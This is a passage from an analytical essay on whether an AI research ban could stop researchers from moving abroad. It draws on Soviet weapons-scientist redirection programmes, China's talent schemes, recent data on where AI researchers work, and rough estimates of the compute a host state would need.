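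In November 2011, the IAEA (2011) reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran with a system for setting off explosives at many points at once and with the equipment for measuring the result. The agency did not name the expert, but journalists soon identified him as Danilenko. In its final assessment, the IAEA (2015) wrote only that Iran "could have benefitted" from him, and recorded Iran's explanation that he had come to work on nanodiamonds.

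Danilenko denies working on weapons. He told RFE/RL that he understood nothing about nuclear physics and had only lectured on making diamonds. He also argued that Iran would not have let him leave if he had known its secrets. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since the Soviet Union held its leading German scientists for years because they knew its secrets. Porter (2011), in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, defended him as one of the world's top nanodiamond specialists and said he had worked on nothing else.

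That last claim is hard to sustain. In *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, Gorwitz searched the Russian scientific literature and found papers by Danilenko from 1987 and 1989 on detonation energy and measuring shock waves. Gorwitz also notes that Danilenko told the IAEA he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes. In *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program*, Albright, Brannan and colleagues concluded that he may have been important to Iran's work on detonation. David Albright, a former inspector, told RFE/RL that an instrument Iran tested in 2003 matched one in a paper Danilenko had co-authored more than a decade earlier.

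Other evidence concerns a large steel chamber that Iran allegedly installed at its Parchin military site in 2000 for explosive tests. Its reported dimensions matched a design in Danilenko's publications. But Robert Kelley, another former inspector, dismissed the chamber as unimportant in Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011), arguing that weapons designers do such tests in the open air. Inspectors who entered the building in 2015 found no chamber. The IAEA judged that Iran's extensive alterations to the site before then had seriously undermined the agency's ability to check.

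There is good evidence that Danilenko had knowledge useful for a bomb and that people connected with a weapons programme hired him. It is uncertain what he told them. The case shows how hard it would be to police an expert's work from its description alone. He was officially a diamond specialist on a civilian contract, and he may have believed that the work was civilian. An AI researcher who took a job in a permitted field abroad could pass on restricted methods in much the same way.

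Danilenko also approached Iran himself. A government that watched only for foreign recruiters would have missed him.

### The International Science and Technology Center

The main Western response was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), the redirection programme that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded it in Moscow, and it began operations in 1994.

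Scientists applied to the centre in teams, proposing civilian research, preferably with some commercial use. Each team had to include some weapons researchers, and teams competed for the grants. The centre also paid for travel, training and help with patents. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by December 2007 the centre had funded 2,578 projects involving 69,218 people, at a cost of $785.2 million.

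That works out at about $305,000 per project and $11,300 per participant, including any spending on equipment. Over 14 years, the programme cost its funders about $56 million a year. This was little money for the governments involved, but it bought a lot in a country where $500 had recently been a year's salary. Other foreign donors were active too, and the former head of a Russian research foundation estimated that by 1995 about half of the country's basic science depended on foreign money.

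The United States ran its own related schemes, the largest of which, in the records here, was the Department of Energy's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which also began in 1994. It paired institutes in the former Soviet Union with American laboratories and companies, in the hope that the companies would eventually create permanent jobs. The ISTC and two similar organisations sent its payments straight to participants' personal bank accounts. Direct payment presumably made it harder for an institute's director to take the money, and it gave each scientist a personal reason to stay with the project. From 1998 to 2006 another programme, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, tried to create jobs in the closed cities where Russia made its nuclear weapons.

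Russia eventually lost interest in the ISTC, and President Dmitry Medvedev issued a decree on withdrawing from it on 11 August 2010. Schweitzer's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* reprints the decree and the diplomatic note that followed. The centre later moved to Kazakhstan. By then the Russian economy had recovered, and the government was again paying for defence research. A foreign-funded programme can therefore reach a country's experts only while their government allows it, and that government may want them back.

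### What Russian scientists said they would do

Ball and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to find out whether the grants worked. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian survey firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists for them at 20 institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports that about a fifth said they would consider working in what American officials called a rogue state. The survey's examples were Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

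According to the Wilson Center, 12 percent of scientists who had received a Western grant would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go. Experience of weapons research made no difference. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, which suggests that some people in the affected professions would accept exit controls.

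With about 300 people in each group, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 13 points. But Western donors did not award grants at random. Scientists who won them were likely to have good foreign contacts, which might have given them better prospects than a job in Iran even without a grant.

Selection might account for the whole gap between grant recipients and other scientists, but it would have to be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 percent of scientists with good Western contacts would consider working for a rogue state, compared with 30 percent of those without, and that grants have no effect. The survey's figures would still appear if 72 percent of grant recipients and 20 percent of the others had such contacts, which is a large difference but a possible one.

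Russian foundations also awarded grants competitively, but *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a 2005 conference paper based on the same data, reports that these grants did not make scientists less willing to work in rogue states. If the Western result simply reflected good scientists winning grants, Russian grants should have shown a similar pattern. However, Russian grants were much smaller. In 2001 the main Russian foundation's largest awards were about $5,200 for a team of six to ten people, or at most about $870 each. The contrast might mean that foreign contacts matter, or simply that scientists need a larger sum before they change their plans.

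A better test would compare grant recipients with rejected applicants, since both groups had wanted Western money. The sample included 72 rejected applicants, about 12 percent of the total, but the published figure of 25 percent combines them with people who had never applied. Even if their results had been reported separately, the margin of error would have been roughly 10 points in either direction.

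The firm's interviewers told scientists that the study would evaluate Western support for Russian science, which may also have affected their answers. Grant recipients who wanted the programme to continue had a reason to present themselves as loyal, and scientists without grants had a reason to suggest that they might be dangerous without help. The US State Department, which sponsored the study, also helped to fund the ISTC, and Ball's laboratory took part in the IPP. Gerber and Ball say that State Department officials never pressed them to shape the results, and there is no sign that anyone did.

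The survey was also least likely to include the most mobile scientists. The firm had to replace 230 of the scientists it originally chose, including 130 who were working abroad or somewhere distant and 83 who had left their institute. Russia's nuclear ministry also refused access to its institutes, so the survey excluded the people most likely to know how to build a nuclear weapon.

In 2004 Gerber and Ball surveyed 600 scientists at eleven closed biological institutes. The institutes gave access only if their own employees conducted the interviews, so a scientist who might work for North Korea would have had to say so to a colleague. Gerber and Ball considered the results too doubtful to combine with the main survey, though answers about changes in Russian science and scientists' responsibilities were very similar in both.

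Saying that one would consider a job is also very different from taking it. If 12 percent of the ISTC's 69,218 participants had been willing to consider working for a rogue state, that would be about 8,300 people. Only a handful of cases have become public. Some may have stayed secret, but thousands of foreign scientists would be difficult to hide in four closely watched countries. Many respondents probably meant that they would listen to an offer, and most never got one.

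Moral views might not have kept these scientists from working for other states. When Gerber and Ball ran discussion groups with Russian physicists, all of whom had received ISTC money, two of the four groups rejected the idea that scientists are responsible for how others use their work. One group compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever clients pay for. If the grants kept such scientists at home, they probably did so by appealing to self-interest, and a better offer from abroad could have drawn them away.

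### Grants from George Soros

Ganguli studied a programme that gave out money by a simple rule, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a grant from the qualities of the person who received it. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation wanted to move quickly, so instead of judging proposals it offered $500 to basic scientists who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions, such as having earned no more than $1,000 in 1992. Recipients had to promise to spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked whether they did. More than 26,000 people received the money, about $13 million in total.

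A physicist with two papers from 1992 and a third from 1988 would qualify for the grant, but one whose third paper was from 1987 would not. The two are probably very similar in ability and ambition, so any later difference between groups of such people can reasonably be attributed to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The rule only partly determined who received a grant in Ganguli's data, because many eligible scientists never applied and errors in matching names put some grants on the wrong side of the cutoff. Just above the cutoff, 26 percent of scientists received a grant, compared with 11 percent just below it. To estimate the effect of a grant, she therefore had to scale up the differences she observed. For example, eligible scientists published about 0.4 more papers between 1994 and 1997. If only 15 in every 100 received a grant because of the rule,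 and they accounted for the whole difference, each must have published about 2.6 more papers. Her more careful estimate was 1.9.

The table gives her estimates of the grant's effects, in percentage points, on staying in science and on emigration among those who stayed in science. She counted people as staying in science if they were still publishing.

| Outcome | All scientists | Moscow | Elsewhere |
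|---|---|---|---|
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | +8 (not significant) | −54 (not significant) | +38 |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | +41 | −5 (not significant) | +62 (borderline) |
| Emigrated after 1993 | −12 (not significant) | −32 | +4 (not significant) |

Outside Moscow, where there was little other funding, the grants seem to have kept many scientists in research. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the later version, also found that the grants kept people in science and more than doubled publications for those near the cutoff. The grants were only $500, but many recipients had almost no other income.

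The evidence on emigration is weaker, and the grants had no significant effect on it overall. In Moscow they apparently reduced emigration by 32 percentage points, but that is implausibly large. Only about 10 percent of the scientists just below the cutoff in the whole sample emigrated, and although Moscow's rate may have been higher, it was probably not three times as high. The Moscow estimate comes from scaling up a small difference, which also scales up the noise, so its direction is more reliable than its size. Ganguli suggests that the money mattered in Moscow because people there had more opportunity to leave.

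A second kind of Soros grant had the opposite effect. It gave about 2,000 leading scientists an extra $1,000 to share among members of their research teams. Ganguli compared the recipients with similar scientists who had narrowly failed to qualify, and found that the recipients were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. She thinks the money may have kept them productive long enough to find a job abroad. Grants meant to keep scientists at home can also make them more attractive to foreign employers if the money funds good, visible research.

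The scientists in Ganguli's study did not have to know anything about weapons. ISTC grants also required continuing work on a project, whereas Soros's $500 was in practice a gift. The study therefore supports the claim that money affects scientists' careers in a crisis better than the claim that it keeps weapons designers away from Iran.

### Audits of the American programmes

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit of the IPP by the US Government Accountability Office, found that much of the programme's money did not go to weapons scientists. It examined 97 projects that had paid about 6,450 scientists. More than half of these scientists had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and about 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed to Soviet weapons programmes. According to the environmental group Bellona, people without weapons experience received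 about $10 million, or 40 percent of what these projects paid their staff.

Some of this was by design, because a weapons expert may not be able to run a civilian project without assistants and administrators. A few people may also have concealed secret work from a foreign funder. But officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them attract and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. The programme was therefore helping some weapons institutes train a new generation of scientists, contrary to its purpose.

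The Department of Energy's claims about permanent jobs were also doubtful. It said the IPP had created 2,790, relying on companies and institutes to report the numbers honestly. One Russian institute had supposedly gained 350 jobs, but its officials told the auditors that it had employed only 160 people, most of them part-time.

GAO also found that nobody had decided when the programme should end. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency said the programme was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong. The State Department, which supported the ISTC, had a method for deciding when an institute no longer needed help, but the Department of Energy was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that State had judged no longer needed it. The Department of Energy had also extended the programme to Iraq and Libya. It accepted most of GAO's recommendations but disagreed that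 it needed to reassess the programme.

According to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an earlier GAO audit found that the IPP spent 63 percent of its money in the United States and that some of the scientists it paid were still assisting weapons programmes in Russia and elsewhere. Congress responded by barring payments to anyone who had no weapons background or was still working on such weapons. The 2007 audit suggests that the ban on paying people without a weapons background did not work well.

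An institute could still sell technology and expertise abroad even if its scientists worked full time on civilian projects. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that some institutes that received IPP money also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. The power station was a legal civilian project, but the institutes' involvement led some members of Congress to ask whether the United States was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme.

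The audits do not rule out that the programmes kept some scientists from leaving, since a scheme can waste half its money and still reach the few hundred people who matter. But the IPP did not rank scientists or institutes by how dangerous their knowledge was, so its managers could not say whether it had reached those people. A government that paid AI researchers to comply with a ban would have the same problem if it measured success by how many it paid.

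### Whether the threat was misjudged

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study biological weapons programmes, argue that much of the knowledge needed to make these weapons is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't easily write it down. It is also spread across a team whose members know different parts of the process and have learned to work together. One scientist who moves to a badly organised foreign laboratory takes only a fraction of this knowledge with him. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore think Western governments misunderstood the danger, because the usual fear was that a scientist could reproduce a weapon from memory for any state that hired him.

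Soviet experience gives this argument some support. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, needed years to produce an anthrax weapon that other Soviet institutes had already developed, even though it had their instructions and some of their staff. If moving the work within one country was this hard, an Iranian laboratory with two or three Russian recruits would presumably have struggled.

The argument is strongest for biological weapons, which depend on growing and processing living organisms. It may apply less to Danilenko's field, where one specialist could save a foreign team years by telling it which measurements to make. It is also weaker for organised recruitment. The specialists from the Makeyev bureau had worked together and were travelling as a group, so North Korea would have acquired part of a team.

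If the sceptics are right, the case for the grants is also weaker. The ISTC's supporters can cite as a success that few Soviet weapons experts are known to have gone to hostile states, but the number might have been low without the grants. Such states made few offers, Russian security officers stopped some of the people who accepted, and most scientists preferred Germany or a new career in Moscow. Nobody tracked where grant recipients and similar weapons experts without grants went in order to compare the two groups. The most direct evidence that the grants kept scientists away from hostile states is therefore still Ball and Gerber's survey, which measured what people said they would consider.

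## State talent programmes and where AI researchers move now

The states that tried to hire Soviet weapons experts had little to offer except money. Since 2008 China has offered scientists abroad money, laboratories and research teams of their own, so its record is a better guide to how strongly a rich state outside an AI ban could attract researchers.

### The Thousand Talents Plan

China launched the Thousand Talents Plan to bring in leading scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, most of them Chinese people who had trained in the West. Few had been coming back on their own. Within a decade the plan had attracted more than 7,000 people.

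Some recruits moved to China full time. Others kept their jobs at foreign universities and spent part of the year in China, which suited eminent scientists who did not want to give up a permanent post.

In 2011 the Chinese government added a scheme for foreigners without Chinese ancestry. *Detailed Rules for the "Thousand Talents Program" High-Level Foreign Expert Project*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the terms. Recruits had to work in China for at least nine months a year for three years. The central government gave each of them 1 million yuan (about $143,000), and the employer added 3 to 5 million yuan for research. Anyone who broke the contract had to return part of the money. The scheme aimed to recruit only 50 to 100 people a year.

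The youth track, Young Thousand Talents, began in 2010. It recruited scientists, mostly under 40, and required them to move full time. Each received 500,000 yuan and a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan, which universities or local governments often matched. The programme made offers to more than 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). CSET's *Chinese Talent Programs* reports that the vast majority of the jobs offered were civilian.

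The part-time posts caused most of the trouble with American authorities. Accepting one was legal, but scientists with federal grants had to declare it, and some of the Chinese contracts forbade recruits to tell their home university. In January 2020 the FBI arrested Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, for lying about his links to the plan, and a jury convicted him the following year. The disputes continued after the China Initiative ended. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle claims that it had failed to disclose a researcher's participation in time.

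Under an AI ban, a state outside it could learn from a restricted expert by giving her a part-time post, without her moving home or leaving her main employer. An enforcement agency that counted only emigrants would miss her.

### Who accepted and who declined

Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, studied the first four groups of scientists to receive offers from the youth track. They found 339 who had moved to China and 73 who had turned the offer down. This 82 percent acceptance rate is weak evidence about scientists in general, because only applicants could receive offers.

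Judged by papers published before the move, those who accepted ranked on average in the top 15 percent of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, while those who declined ranked in the top 10 percent. Those who declined also had more research funding and were more likely to hold a faculty post already, rather than work in someone else's laboratory. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*, the best researchers also preferred the West because officials interfered less in their work.

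Over the next seven years, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad. They were first author on fewer papers and last author on more, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. In laboratory sciences, the last author usually runs the group. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to larger teams and more funding, and Wang told Axios that many returnees had not had the chance to lead a group in America or Europe.

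Some of the gain is almost automatic, since the head of a laboratory is named as an author on her students' work. The returnees' careers may also have been about to improve anyway, which their earlier publications would not show. But the differences between fields support the explanation based on resources. The gain was largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, which need equipment and staff, and did not appear in mathematics or theoretical physics.

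Frontier AI is closer to chemistry in this respect, because researchers need a great deal of computing power to test their ideas. A state outside a ban might get a lot from researchers who had been junior at home if it could supply that computing power. Otherwise, its recruits would lack the kind of resources that made China's returnees productive.

The programme failed to attract the very best scientists because they already had good posts and plenty of money. A ban would take away the equivalent from the best AI researchers, who would then be choosing between a foreign laboratory and permitted work that might interest them much less. A scheme that now attracts only second-tier researchers could therefore attract the best ones under a ban.

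### Successor schemes and their terms

China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, when American investigators began looking into it, and later revived it in other forms. The main successor is Qiming ("Enlightenment"), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2023), based on more than 500 government documents and several unnamed sources, reported that Qiming covers sensitive fields such as semiconductors and does not publish its recruits' names. It also reported that typical signing bonuses were 3 to 5 million yuan, with help to buy a home.

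People who found candidates could also be rewarded. The city of Huzhou would pay employers up to 1.5 million yuan for a successful nomination to Qiming. One headhunter offered researchers as much as 15 million yuan and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate.

The reported results were less impressive. The city of Zhuji had more than 200 applicants for talent programmes in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back to China. Zhejiang province had recruited 48 of the 200 technology experts it wanted within five years. Reuters' sources said that many Chinese chip experts abroad worried about the political climate, China's weaker position in chip development, and programmes that "could change overnight". Some feared American investigators. Chinese companies sometimes offered such people jobs at their foreign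 branches instead.

Local governments have continued to make offers in 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Applications open for the 2026 Shanghai Magnolia Talent Program Pujiang Project* (2026) advertises a fixed grant of 300,000 yuan for a two-year research project. China Services Info's *OVC launches initiative to attract global AI talent* describes support of up to 13.5 million yuan for AI recruits to Optics Valley, a technology district in Wuhan. The district says it will judge recruits without regard to degrees, titles or publications. A team leader can nominate three core members for a separate award. Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, from a company that sells intelligence on such programmes, reports a proposal for Beijing to recruit 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe, in fields including AI.

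| Offer | What it provides | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign experts, 2011 | Personal subsidy | $143,000 |
| | Research funds | $430,000–710,000 |
| Youth track | Personal award | $70,000 |
| | Research grant | $140,000–430,000 |
| Qiming, 2023 | Signing bonus | $420,000–700,000 |
| Shanghai, 2026 | Research grant | $44,000 |
| Optics Valley, 2026 | All support, at most | $1.96 million |

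These sums would matter a great deal to a postdoctoral researcher but much less to someone at a frontier company. Kabir reports that Anthropic's compensation costs average about $107,000 per employee per month, so a Qiming bonus equals four to seven months of that amount. Under a ban, the bonus would look larger because researchers would compare it with the pay for permitted work.

### Where top AI researchers work

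China has nonetheless overtaken the United States as a workplace for top AI researchers. The table combines Sheehan and Zhuang's counts of authors at the NeurIPS conference with counts from a September 2026 study by Carnegie China, a research centre, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

| Year | Count | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
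| 2019 | NeurIPS authors | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS authors | 42% | 28% |
| 2022 | Carnegie China | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| 2025 | Carnegie China | 34.2% | 40.6% |

Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Peking University and Tsinghua University now lead the ranking of employers. Counts like these may understate the American share, because they generally rely on published papers and the leading American companies publish little of their most advanced work. Still, a change this large in three years is probably real.

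Return migration explains little of the fall in the American share of researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 675 researchers from 2019 to 2025, and ten of the 100 Chinese-born researchers in the sample went to China. Those ten moves would have lowered the American share by only about 1.5 percentage points in six years, but it fell by 12 points in three years in the Carnegie China figures.

Most of the change seems to have come from people who never left China. In 2019, 56 percent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were studying or working in the United States, and 37 percent were at Chinese institutions. The group grew from 29 percent of all authors in 2019 to nearly half in 2022, and more of them stayed in China. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports that a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford similarly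 concluded that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad.

If the United States alone banned frontier research, Americans who emigrated to China would join a workforce that already includes two-fifths of the world's top researchers. They might bring knowledge of particular companies' methods, but China would no longer depend on them for general competence.

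Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in America, 41 now work for American companies, 40 are professors and six are still in training. Many moved from universities to companies over the six years. Company jobs partly explain the high stay rate, and a ban would close many of them.

### Returns and arrivals in 2026

Newspapers give the impression of a much larger movement. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China, where DeepSeek's success has given them an example of what they could achieve. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) names people who moved in the first half of the year, including a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. But a list of ten people from all of science doesn't show how often AI researchers move,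 and such articles don't usually count the people who moved the other way.

China has particularly struggled to attract people with no family or educational ties to it. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person in China had moved the other way. Few foreigners came through the youth track either, although it was open to every nationality.

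Recent visa changes ought to help China attract researchers. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates enter without an invitation from an employer. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The 30-to-one ratio is for 2025, which is too early to show whether either change made a difference.

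Other figures suggest that the flow into the United States has weakened. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) summarises data from the company Zeki on about 800,000 people working in AI in 115 countries. The net inflow of top talent began to fall in late 2022, and by 2025 as many were leaving as arriving. Zeki blames cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by large companies and other countries' efforts to build their own AI. Its data exclude China, so they don't cover moves between China and the United States.

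The measured rates allow a rough estimate of what China would gain from an American ban. The three American companies in the first section's table named 2,164 contributors. If 27 percent of them were of Chinese origin, as at American institutions in 2019, that would be about 580 people. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 58 of them would go to China in six years without any ban. If a ban raised the share to half, a figure invented for illustration, about 290 would go, compared with the 544 people named by the three Chinese companies. The response of these researchers would matter much more than that of the others, because China has hardly ever managed to recruit the others.

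### Pay in 2025 and 2026

The highest offers have come from American companies competing with one another. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, roughly double an offer he had refused. The offer was exceptional, and much of it was in shares. Anthropic's average of $1.3 million a year is a better guide to what an ordinary employee at a frontier company would cost.

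A rich state could afford to pay a small group of researchers extraordinary sums. Paying 150 people $250 million each over four years would cost $37.5 billion, and Abu Dhabi's state investment funds manage more than a trillion dollars. The existing Chinese programmes are therefore a poor guide to the most a determined government could offer. Physics World notes that the youth track used less than 0.5 percent of China's academic research budget.

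But Meta was asking people to change employers within the same industry, and often within the same part of California. Its offers show what companies will pay for an expert, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would take to move her to a country she had never wanted to live in.

### What researchers want from a destination

The most direct evidence on where AI researchers might move is now old. In September and October 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). They asked respondents which countries they had a greater than 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Among respondents living outside each country, 58 percent named the United States, 35 percent Britain, 28 percent Canada, 25 percent Switzerland and 16 percent France.

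China was not in the top five overall, but 53 percent of people with a first degree from China named it. France and Switzerland also appealed mostly to people who had studied nearby, while the United States was popular with every group.

The survey also asked what mattered when considering a move:

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
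| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations there | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

The survey did not list pay as a separate option, so we cannot use it to estimate how much money would compensate for a worse lifestyle or a repressive government. Only 17 percent of those invited replied, and having a 25 percent chance of moving is far from deciding to move. The researchers also answered before ChatGPT existed, when China had far fewer frontier companies and salaries were lower.

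People may expect a country to lead in science without wanting to move there. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of *Nature* readers in which more than 60 percent expected China to produce the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there. Sources told Reuters in 2023 that Chinese chip experts abroad hesitated to move to China because of politics and the country's weaker position in their field.

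More recent reporting suggests that the ability to move is becoming unequal. In CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at a Singapore research school, expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders because they have the contacts and money, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. If he is right, making migration inconvenient would be least effective on the few hundred people a ban would most need to keep at home.

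The 91 percent figure could be evidence for or against researchers leaving under a ban. At present it favours the United States, which has the best opportunities. If a ban ended those opportunities in every member state, a mediocre laboratory outside could become the best place to do frontier research. The other factors would change much less. A researcher who disliked a foreign state's political climate would presumably still dislike it after the ban.

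### Recruitment by the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the clearest cases of states with plenty of money and few AI researchers. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and later hired Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, to lead it. The Emirates also offer skilled foreigners ten-year residence permits and do not tax salaries. The lack of income tax attracts American citizens less, because they owe US federal tax on most of what they earn abroad.

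The university has had some success in hiring professors, but in 2025 it also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, which gave it access to people who wanted to stay in California. It would have had less reason to do this if it could easily persuade researchers to move to Abu Dhabi. American authorities could close such a laboratory under a ban, and its staff would then have to emigrate, work in secret or give up the work.

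Zeki forecasts that the Gulf states will gain top researchers, according to Tech.co. Carnegie China's figures to date are less encouraging for countries outside the United States and China. Those two countries together had 73.5 percent of top researchers in 2022 and 74.8 percent in 2025, so the combined share of all other countries fell from 26.5 to 25.2 percent while several of them were spending heavily on AI. The Gulf states may have gained at Europe's expense, since Stan reports that Oxford and ETH Zurich dropped out of the top group of employers, but any gain was too small to raise the combined share.

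### Russian technology workers after 2022

Russia's experience suggests that a closed state may struggle to keep even its own experts. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions cut Russian programmers off from foreign clients and tools, and in September many men risked being called up.

Johannes Wachs (2023), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, tracked the locations that active software developers listed on GitHub. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of those who had been in Russia in early 2021 listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent in similar nearby countries not directly involved in the war in Ukraine. A further 13.2 percent of the Russian developers had hidden their location, compared with 2.4 percent in the other countries, so the true share who left may have been higher. Those who left had been more active and had worked with more people than those who stayed.

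The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than most newspaper accounts of an exodus, though it concerns ordinary programmers more than AI researchers. It also shows how quickly skilled people can leave when conditions get bad enough. In less than two years, the war and its consequences seem to have driven out about 8 percent of Russia's developers, while nearly nine-tenths kept a Russian address or hid their location.

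Many Russian developers went to Georgia, Armenia and Cyprus. Wachs estimated that the arrivals increased the number of developers in Georgia by 94 percent. These countries were nearby and easy for Russians to enter, though none was a centre of the software industry. People leaving in a hurry may choose a place they can reach over one that would be best for their career. If an AI ban began suddenly, researchers might therefore go first to different places from those they named in surveys.

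Some technology specialists who left Russia kept working for Russian employers. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 had left and that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. He had a motive to make the loss look small, but if the 80 percent figure is even roughly right, counting emigrants would greatly overstate how much labour Russian companies lost.

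Many programmers have recently left Russia, which suggests that a state like it could struggle to recruit foreign researchers if it stayed outside an AI ban. It would also have to assure them that it would let them go home.

### If the United States and China both joined

AI researchers now mostly move to places with good pay, computing power and colleagues they can learn from. The United States and China offer all three, and a ban covering both would remove them as destinations. The table gives a rough judgement of what states outside the ban could offer.

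| Possible host | Pay | Computing power | Experienced colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Canada | Good, but often from American companies | Moderate | Many |
| Japan, South Korea, Israel | Good | Moderate | Some |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Very high if the state chose | Growing, on imported chips | Few |
| Russia | Limited | Little | Some, after heavy losses |
| North Korea | High for a few people | Very little | Very few |

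Britain, France and Canada come closest to offering everything, and they were among the five most popular destinations in Zwetsloot and colleagues' survey. But Google DeepMind, London's largest frontier laboratory, belongs to an American company, and an American ban would probably apply to it. France has Mistral, an independent developer in Paris. All three countries are American allies, as are Japan and South Korea. If MIRI is right that an agreement between America and China would attract nearly everyone else, these states would be among the first to join.

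The Gulf states would then be the most plausible rich hosts. They could offer money immediately, and perhaps enough computing power to attract researchers if members of the ban did not cut off their chip supply, but they would have trouble offering colleagues. Russia could offer a few colleagues. North Korea could offer little except money, and researchers might doubt that they would be allowed to leave the country with it.

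However, a state can use money to provide some of a researcher's colleagues. A researcher who would refuse to be the first to arrive might agree to be the twentieth. A state could therefore fail to recruit anyone by approaching people one at a time, but succeed by making offers to twenty people who already work together and telling each of them that the others are coming. North Korea made this kind of offer to the missile specialists from Makeyev, and Optics Valley's scheme similarly has a leader bring her core team. Nearly all the current data covers individual moves, so it would give little warning of a group move.

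## What departing researchers could build in a state outside the ban

Twenty experienced researchers who moved to the Gulf together would still need chips, electricity, training data and probably an existing model to start from. Their departure would harm a ban to the extent that it led somebody to build a forbidden system sooner. It could speed this up by several years or hardly at all, depending largely on the resources the host state could provide.

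### What frontier development needs besides people

Scher and colleagues note that frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. The table gives a rough cost at late-2026 prices. It uses a rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, a high-end AI chip, from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It also assumes each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round guess.

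| Size of training run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the draft treaty's limit | About 120 | $2 million |
| 4 × 10²⁴, about the size of DeepSeek-R1 | About 460 | $8 million |
| 10²⁶ | About 12,000 | $200 million |
| 10²⁷ | About 116,000 | $2 billion |

Almost any state could find the few hundred chips needed to break the treaty's limit. Building a model well beyond the best existing ones would probably take tens of thousands of chips. These estimates don't include the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one.

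Data is easier to get. Much of it is public text, and developers can add to it by distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A host state could keep distilling from the AI services that a ban left running, unless the companies prevented it. But those services would no longer improve much, and distillation alone would probably not produce models much better than theirs.

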